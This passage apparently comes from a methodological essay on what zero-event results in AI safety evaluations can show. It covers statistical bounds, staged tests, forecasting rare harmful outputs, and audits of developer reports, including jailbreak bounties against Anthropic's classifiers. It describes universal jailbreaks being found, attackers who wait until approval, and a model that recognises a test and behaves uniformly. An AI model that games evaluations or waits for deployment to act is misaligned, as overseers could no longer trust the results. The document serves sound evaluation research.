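Kaur calculates the point at which a given budget runs out. Suppose that a model with elevated risk has an event rate of *p* and an acceptable model has a rate of *r* × *p*. By the likelihood ratio used earlier to set the power, *N* trials without an event multiply the odds of elevated risk by [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*N*, or about e^(−*Np*(1 − *r*)) when *p* is small. If the evaluator can afford *N* trials and wants a clean result to cut the odds to a fraction τ of their starting value, then

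lowest informative rate ≈ −ln τ / [*N* × (1 − *r*)]

In Kaur's example, *N* is 100,000 and both *r* and τ are one half, which gives a rate of 1.4 in 100,000. If the elevated rate is lower than that, 100,000 trials without an event would not halve the odds that the model has the elevated rate. *r* is one half throughout the table.

| Independent trials | Lowest rate at which a clean result halves the odds | Lowest rate at which it divides them by ten |
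|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 720 | 1 in 220 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 22,000 |

Halving the odds is a low standard, since the cautious regulator in the earlier example needed to divide them by a hundred. The choice of *r* matters less than the budget, because the rates in the table would only fall by half even if an acceptable model never produced an event.

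The calculation assumes approximately independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. If trials are correlated, the lowest rate the experiment can test is higher. An evaluator can also change the scoring rule to count borderline answers, which raises the event rate and may make it high enough to test. But if no borderline or dangerous answers appear, the result shows only that the two together are rarer than, say, one in a thousand, not that dangerous answers are rarer than one in 100,000.

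Kaur says the limit would move if someone showed that adaptive elicitation needs fewer trials than the usual 1/*p* as events become rarer, but suspects that adaptive testing often makes matters worse. If a model recognises a test and settles on one strategy for all of it, every trial depends on that one decision, and more trials can't reveal anything beyond it. Kaur doesn't claim to have proved that this settles the question, or that any particular kind of weapons risk lies below the limit.

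At these rates, seeing a harmful answer is more informative than seeing none. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 in 10,000, a clean result provides 0.04 bits of evidence for safety, while one harmful answer provides 0.96 bits against it. Kaur recommends that evaluators who suspect a rate below the limit state that negative results are inconclusive and name the other evidence they rely on.

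### The same limit in aircraft software

Software engineers ran into this problem with aircraft. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

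Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a very low failure rate. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once every ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

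Engineers hoped to do better by fixing each bug they found and projecting the improvement forward. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli re-analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testers tend to find the common bugs first, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A developer who patches a model after every successful elicitation should expect the same pattern, with each remaining method taking longer to find than the last.

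Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that software that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing will run for a further time *t* without failing. If the evaluator had no prior information about the failure rate, this chance is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. The forecast for attempts after release is the discrete version of this result. After 2,302 trials without a success, the next 2,302 attempts have about an even chance of including one.

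Other evidence helps only modestly. Suppose a developer has built ten earlier models by the same method and all ten had acceptable rates. With a uniform prior on the method's success rate, the probability that the eleventh model's rate is also acceptable is 11/12, and that assumes the eleventh resembles the others. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Someone who concludes from a 1,000-hour test that software will probably run for a million hours without failing must have more or less believed that before the test.

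People often cite the 1993 paper for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini deny that they set one. The limit depends on how much testing someone can pay for, and cheap computers had already moved it. Once simulated tests are long enough, they argue, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers can be trusted. An evaluator who runs a million AI agents faces the same doubt, because the chance that the whole experiment cannot detect a success soon outweighs the uncertainty from the number of trials.

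### Splitting the task into stages

An evaluator can bound the success rate of a rarely completed task without measuring it directly, by bounding the rates for its more commonly completed stages and multiplying them. To get the flag, a novice might have to find a weakness in a website, use it to log in to the server, and then gain administrator rights. If the success rate at each stage is below 10 percent, the rate for the whole task is below 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

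To have 90 percent confidence that all three bounds hold, the evaluator gives each a third of the permitted 10 percent error. Each stage then needs ln(0.0333)/ln(0.9) = 32.3 trials, rounded up to 33. The three stages together need 99 trials without an event, compared with 2,302 for the direct test. The difference grows as the threshold falls. Five stages bounded at 10 percent each bound the whole task at 1 in 100,000 and take 190 trials instead of 230,258. The formula from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues gives even smaller totals, about 23 for the three-stage task, because it bounds only the product, not each stage.

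Most of that strength comes from assuming that each bound also holds for people who have really succeeded at the stage before. As with the milestones discussed earlier, multiplying the bounds is valid only if this is true. Without that assumption, 99 failures by 99 novices, each tested on one stage, show with 90 percent confidence that fewer than 2.3 percent of the class could do the whole task.

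This condition is hard to meet when nobody completes the first stage, because the second stage then has no successful attempts to start from. The evaluator could instead have more skilled people or AI agents complete the first stage, then give their unedited notes, chat history and half-working login to the second-stage testers. A tidied version may leave out a clue that a real intruder would have noticed. The second-stage testers could be novices who have solved an easier version of the first stage. If one in ten novices can solve it, finding 33 means screening about 330. Each stage's testers should also get the full eight hours, since someone might finish the first two stages quickly and have most of that time left.

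Aircraft engineers also wanted to multiply small probabilities. They planned to have separate teams write versions of the same program, and to use the output most versions agreed on. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and failures are independent, two particular versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that the true rate could be once in ten million hours, and that a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. In elicitation, the equivalent of such an input is a person who is good at every stage.

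The staged test also often fails acceptable models. A stage with a true rate just under 10 percent passes only 3 percent of the time. If the rate is 1 percent at every stage, the whole task would succeed one time in a million, yet the model passes all three stages only 37 percent of the time. Allowing one event per stage and running 51 trials at each, or 153 in total, raises this to 75 percent.

The plan will also fail if one stage is easy, for example if half of novices find the weakness in the website, however hard the other stages are. The evaluator can leave that stage out and bound the other two at about 3.2 percent each, which takes 94 trials per stage, but must decide this before seeing any results.

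### Extrapolating from measured probabilities

When the trial is a prompt, an evaluator can learn more from each failure. A prompt that draws a refusal may still have a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a dangerous answer. Someone with access to the model's output probabilities can calculate the chance of a specific answer without waiting for it to appear. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method like the staged test, which multiplies conditional probabilities across a series of score levels. Alternatively, an evaluator can measure the risk of many prompts and project the trend to untried prompts.

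Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed such a projection in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher scores.

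For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability *p* of at least one in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, it reaches 6.1 and then 4.1. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 1.7 percent of the time, although a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

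Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), and 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

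Most of these forecasts concerned the chance of one fixed sentence or keyword, which is easier to compute than the chance of useful help. In a smaller test, the researchers generated hundreds of answers per prompt and counted those containing the keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the method then correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. All the prompts came from the same source as the test set, and none were written by someone adapting to the model's replies.

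According to a later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the forecast works only if the line stays straight all the way to the scale of deployment, which it doesn't for several common distributions, including the normal and lognormal. The test set must also contain the kinds of prompts that will score highest. If one kind of request makes up 1 in 50,000 prompts, a test set of 1,000 will probably miss it, but a deployment of a million will include about twenty. In one of the paper's examples, which used natural prompts, the highest deployment scores lay above the line, so the forecast was too low.

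*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It took 309 requests with 25 paraphrases of each, estimated the risk of 30 percent of these prompts, and reliably predicted the chance that the highest risk among the rest would exceed various thresholds. This was an easier test, because the second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. It was easier still if the split put paraphrases of the same request in both sets, because the second set would then closely resemble the first.

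Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. Butler and Finelli's objection to reliability models applies here. Researchers can check a statistical model only where events are common enough to observe, and a good fit there is little reason to trust it where events are rarer. A forecast of high risk is still useful, because the developer can look for the prompts responsible and fix the problem, but a forecast of low risk is a weak reason to release an AI model if the average error is a factor of 50.

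The method covers only part of the problem for novices. A novice's attempt either succeeds or fails, and an evaluator can't observe how likely the other outcome was. But the evaluator could generate many replies to each message that novices sent and record how often a reply contains the decisive step. This would reveal near misses caused by an unlucky reply, though it wouldn't show whether the novice would have recognised the step and used it.

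### Claims about effort

An event rate describes random draws from a class, so it doesn't describe an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker rephrases the request after a refusal and tries another approach when one fails. If someone publishes a prompt that works, thousands of people can switch to it the same day, and the rate in the class may jump from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1 without any change in the model. The average over all attackers' methods is then a poor guide to the best method they can find, which is what matters.

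Random sampling can bound a model's average performance whatever its internal structure. Worst-case performance is harder to bound because a model's failures could all fall on a few inputs that the tests miss. Without some knowledge of the model's structure, no feasible number of queries can rule this out in general. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this claim. For example, if a model gives the dangerous answer only after a particular 40-bit code, random guesses succeed about once in a trillion attempts, but anyone who has the code succeeds every time.

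The evaluator can instead make a claim about how much effort elicitation takes, for example that a team of three security engineers would need more than 100 hours. Each trial is then a whole campaign, and the result applies to attackers much stronger than novices. If ten independent teams all fail within 100 hours, the evaluator can say with 90 percent confidence that fewer than 21 percent of such teams would succeed in that time. That bound is far above 1 in 100,000, and no calculation converts it into a rate for novices. It may be enough if very few teams that skilled would try, or if the teams that would try have easier ways of doing the same harm.

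An experiment in which nobody succeeds is only weak evidence about what much more effort would achieve. If success is equally likely in every hour, Littlewood and Strigini's formula requires 900 hours without a success to give a 90 percent chance that the next 100 hours will also pass without one. Splitting the 900 hours among nine teams would be quicker, but teams learn as they work, so their later hours may be more likely to produce a success. If a working method takes a team 200 hours to develop, nine teams with 100 hours each will never find it.

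A few campaigns can still give strong evidence about the model. In Kaur's example, one failed campaign divided the odds of elevated risk by nine, so three independent failures would divide them by 729. But Kaur made up the success rates for illustration, and measuring real ones would take many more campaigns. To show with 90 percent confidence that teams succeed against a known dangerous model at least 90 percent of the time, an evaluator needs 22 campaigns that all succeed, so this positive control would take about seven times as much work as the three-campaign test.

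### Attackers who wait for the result

A patient attacker may also do nothing until the evaluation is over. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* analyses this case for robots and tool-using AI agents. It considers an outsider who can interfere with the information a system receives but starts only after the system passes the evaluation.

The proof is short. Until the system passes, everything the evaluator observes has the same probabilities whether or not an attacker is waiting, so the evaluator must pass both cases equally often. Suppose an unattacked system passes with probability at least 1 − γ and is then used *H* times without inspection. If the event rate is *p* without interference and *v* with it, the expected number of additional events is at least

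*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − γ)

With 5,000 uses, a 90 percent chance of passing, and interference that raises the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the attacker causes about 45 extra events. The number of trials doesn't appear in the formula. A stricter test reduces the harm only if it passes fewer unattacked systems, and postponing the decision doesn't help if the system is then used just as much.

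The result holds only if the attacker learns that the system has passed and keeps access afterwards, the decision is final, and nobody inspects later use. The attacker's inactivity must also match normal behaviour in everything the evaluator can see, not just the event rate. Learning the outcome may be easy, since a product launch is public. In one experiment, a language model acting as the attacker saw only unreliable hints about whether the assessment had finished. On average, it put the probability that the assessment had finished at 7 percent during the assessment and 74 percent afterwards. When the hints were coin flips, the averages were 14 and 49 percent.

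Human testers could do the same. Someone who finds the flag on the second day may keep quiet because the method will be worth more after release than the prize is now. The evaluator would record the attempt as a failure. A bigger sample from the same class would include more people with the same motive.

The theorem applies only when the decision is final and no inspection follows, so the remedy is to keep monitoring after approval and be willing to withdraw it. In an experiment where the attacker could see the monitor's rule and current reading, continuous monitoring reduced security violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks. The system also completed fewer tasks because the monitor shut down some runs. This kind of monitor reacts to events that have already happened, so it can cut short a series of thefts but cannot prevent a catastrophe that is the first event.

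## Judging published negative results

A published claim that no tester succeeded rarely comes with the full experimental plan, so readers have to work out what the result rules out. Kaur offers a template for reporting negative results with 22 fields, including how closely the test prompts resemble real traffic and how consistently the model responds to paraphrases. Only a few of the fields are likely to reverse a conclusion. Because the template covers lists of prompts and attack campaigns, it has no field for how the evaluator recruited testers or decided when to stop, although a claim about a class of people needs both.

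With those two additions, a reader can check a claim as follows.

1. Find the unit that counts as one trial: a prompt, a session, a challenge, a person or a campaign. For a claim about the share of people who could succeed, the unit has to be a person.
2. Find the number of units and the number of people behind them. Leave out any unit that could not have produced an event.
3. Count the events under the scoring rule, then look for successes that the evaluator excluded, reclassified or rounded away.
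4. Check who the testers were, how the evaluator recruited them, and which model version, safeguards and time limit they had.
5. Look for a positive control. Without one, the experiment may have been unable to detect a success.
6. Find out when the evaluator decided to stop, and whether there were earlier rounds.
7. Compute the upper bound. At 95 percent confidence, the level in Kaur's template, it is about 3/*n* after no events, 4.7/*n* after one and 6.3/*n* after two.
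8. Compare the bound with the claim. If the publisher gives no acceptable event rate, divide the tolerable number of events by the bound to see how many attempts the result covers.

The choice of denominator alone can change the bound tenfold. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran AI agents' code changes under stricter settings to see whether any accepted change would now fail. None of the 281 changes did, which would give an upper bound of 1.1 percent on the failure rate if all of them counted. But the stricter settings affected only 59 of the changes, so the bound is 5.0 percent. Those 59 came from 25 tasks, and the bound on the share of tasks with a failure is 11.3 percent. A bound below the 3 percent in the paper's hypothesis would have required 99 independent units.

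In a second batch of tasks, the positive control, a solution known to be correct, failed on one task under the normal settings. The plan didn't allow for this, so the researchers called the batch inconclusive. They could have dropped or rerun the task, and few readers would have noticed.

Small samples also need careful wording. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, lists one task with no damage in eight runs. It reports a two-sided interval with an upper limit of 36.9 percent beside the zero and labels the result "no damage observed", which does not go beyond the data.

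### Public test suites

Developers and researchers often test models on public lists of harmful prompts. The table shows what a clean result on three of these lists would establish if the prompts were independent.

| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound after no events | Chance of no events if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% |
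| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |

The AdvBench bound is about one in 174. If 0.1 expected events is tolerable, the bound covers 17 attempts. When a developer uses AdvBench for a harm with a rate near 1 in 10,000, Kaur advises them to claim only this bound, and to report it instead of saying that they observed no harmful outputs.

The largest suite in Kaur's review has 2,100 items, enough for a bound of 0.14 percent. But the items are multiple-choice questions that test knowledge, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how often the model would give a dangerous answer.

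Prompts in these suites also tend to come in families built from the same template. If AdvBench's 520 prompts were in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the bound under a beta-binomial model would be about 1.2 percent, twice the published figure. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for the actual number of prompts and a second bound that allows for the correlation.

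Even a large prompt suite is a poor substitute for testers, because sending each prompt once imitates a person who gives up after one refusal. The prompts also differ from what real users write. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most of the real queries were ordinary, so the suites may be closer to what attackers write.

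### Zeros in developers' reports

The zeros from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mentioned earlier come from an audit in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. The audit looked for one zero or near-zero finding from each of eight developers, in documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Only these three findings came with a count.

| Developer and model | Successes | Unit | 95% upper bound |
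|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | One run of a single task | 26% of runs |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | A challenge, with up to 30 attempts | 53% of challenges |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | A challenge, with 5 to 30 attempts | 21% of challenges |

The bounds treat the units as independent random draws, which is generous when a developer has picked the challenges itself.

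Counting attempts instead of challenges gives lower bounds. Four challenges with 30 independent attempts each make 120 failures, which bound the average success rate per attempt at 2.5 percent for those four challenges only. For Gemini, 13 challenges make between 65 and 390 attempts, which give a bound between 0.8 and 4.5 percent. If an attacker can also try 30 times, the challenge is the better unit to count. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes the same rule for auditing AI research agents, counting a procedure that makes several attempts and keeps the best as one trial. Under its stricter 99 percent confidence standard, 30 clean trials give a bound of 14 percent, and a bound of 1.2 percent requires 384 clean trials.

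Software agents made the attempts in all three cases, so none of the results is direct evidence about novices.

For four other developers, the selected claim has no denominator. Amazon claimed that its model stayed within a threshold, xAI that its model's capability was below professional level, and Meta that its model did not enable any plausible catastrophic risk. Microsoft reported a self-harm defect rate of 0 percent, which may have been rounded. Four harmful answers in 1,000 would round to 0 percent, but the upper bound on the true rate would be 0.9 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if there were none. For the eighth developer, Mistral, a search of 50 news posts found no claim that qualified.

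The audit covered only the earliest suitable document from each developer, so it can't show how common such claims are, and a missing denominator may appear elsewhere in the same developer's reports. The models are also old, but Kaur found much the same in a preliminary review of nine documents from 2023 to 2025. Only one result was reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none was reported with the information needed to account for correlation.

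### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Constitutional classifiers are filters that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic tested them twice with outside participants, who looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports the first test, in which nobody found one. One participant found one in a public demo held soon afterwards, according to an Anthropic blog post also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

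| | First test | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Participants in the headline figure | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Got detailed answers to every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

In the first test, none of the 183 participants succeeded after an average of about 26 hours each, so the upper bound on the share of such people who would succeed with similar effort is 1.6 percent, or about one in 62. With a uniform prior, the forecasting formula for later attempts gives a 65 percent chance that at least one of the next 339 similar people would succeed, so the success in the demo was not surprising. If the true share had been one in 339, the first test would have had a 58 percent chance of finding no successes.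 Even if it had been four in 339, that chance would have been 11 percent.

The demo used different questions from the first test, and Anthropic had been improving the system, so the demo doesn't show that the first system was breakable. The prototype in the first test refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. Even if a much larger test had found no way to break it, the result would have applied to a system that customers were never going to use.

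The two headline numbers of participants aren't comparable either. Anthropic invited 405 people to the first test and counted those who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. For the demo, it counted only users who passed at least one question. A footnote in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* puts the demo's full total at 13,960 users and more than 10,000 hours. One success is 0.3 percent of the 339 users counted but 0.007 percent of all users. The smaller group is the fairer basis for a claim about skilled attackers, though selecting people for partial success makes any success rate look higher. The winner, counted as one participant, was also a team of two.

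The number of events also depends on the definition. Four people got detailed answers to all eight questions in the demo, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. If the claim is that people can't get the answers at all, all four count. In the first test, one report seemed to succeed, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in how Anthropic had deployed the filters and excluded it. Excluding it is reasonable for a claim about the filters, but it counts as an event for a claim about what people could get out of the system, and the bound rises to 2.6 percent. Nine of the 113 reports also answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, which may be enough for an attacker who doesn't need all ten.

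Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the demo. If Anthropic had planned five days instead of seven, it would have published a second negative result. It also announced cash prizes two days after the start, so the prizes, as well as the extra time, may have contributed to the late successes.

Sharma and colleagues had a partial positive control. They ran a random tenth of the queries from the first test on a model without safety training. About 16 percent drew harmful answers, compared with 0.5 percent with both filters in place, so the scoring could detect a success. But this control measured only single answers. A stronger one would have given some testers that model and counted how many obtained all ten answers.

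*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions. In one bounty programme, participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a method that answered every question in detail. Treating each query as a trial would give an upper bound on the success rate of about 5 in a million. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result was accurate for its participants but would have been badly misleading about experts.

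Testers found no universal jailbreak for the newest version in more than 1,700 hours. The only universal jailbreak for one earlier version took 100 hours to find. If finding one for the newest version takes at least as long, 1,700 hours amount to at most 17 full campaigns, and a campaign's chance of success could still be as high as 16 percent.

Comparisons between versions need the same care when events are rare. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries for an older design and 2 in 226,000 for its replacement. They describe the replacement as substantially more robust. If the two designs were equally good and every query were independent, there would be about a one in four chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the replacement.

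### Claims about recent models

In December 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an OpenAI model released the month before. According to the report, an early variant with some of its safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that "refused every request on the task". All the variants with full production safeguards refused as well.

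The early variant is a good positive control because it shows that the requests could get help from the same underlying model. How much the refusals rule out still depends on the number of independent requests. The updated variant had also been repaired, so its refusals are weaker evidence if OpenAI had already seen the requests. A determined person would persist in a way that a benchmark doesn't, so the result supports a claim about how the model responds to these requests, and a much weaker one about what a class of users could obtain.

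Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from a company that tests AI models, estimates a 1.4 percent chance that one jailbreak attempt on chemical weapons gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. This doesn't contradict SecureBio's finding, which concerned biology. A small rate per attempt is more informative than a zero with no stated unit, because readers can use it to estimate the risk from repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of getting through at least once.

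A negative result should also come with the date of testing, because a model's behavior can change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which describes regular testing with 542 biology prompts, notes that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models changed little between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent. A negative result for one version of a model also can't be assumed to hold for the next. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusals "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

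Some reports treat refusals as evidence that the model lacks the capability, which can reverse the conclusion. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), a news report, describes how OpenAI avoided this when it tested GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, on hazardous biological knowledge. The model scored 78.3 percent when refusals counted as wrong, just below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80 percent for high capability. It scored 85.0 percent when refusals counted as right, which was done to estimate what safety training might be hiding. Readers who see a score just under a capability threshold should check how the evaluator scored refusals.

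### What developers can disclose

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. Sharma and colleagues leave out parts of their method to protect the system. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to withhold test questions with dangerous content, successful attack methods, and test sets that could end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators can instead publish how they built and checked the questions, with harmless examples if possible.

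None of these reasons applies to the basic details of an experiment. An attacker would learn almost nothing about how to succeed from the number of people, trials, events and exclusions, the recruitment method, the stopping rule or the success rate on the positive control. Kaur points out that reporting a calibrated bound takes a developer no extra work, since it already has the data. Anthropic published most of these details for its classifier tests, including the unfavourable ones.

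A few numbers are more sensitive. The time each successful attack took, or the success rate on each question, could show attackers where to concentrate. Sharma and colleagues avoid giving success rates by question. They report the range, from four successful reports on the hardest question to more than 30 on the easiest, without identifying either question.

ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. For a negative result, the trusted body could read the transcripts, check the excluded cases and confirm that the scoring caught known successes. The public version would contain the counts, the upper bound, the trusted body's name and any financial ties it has to the developer.
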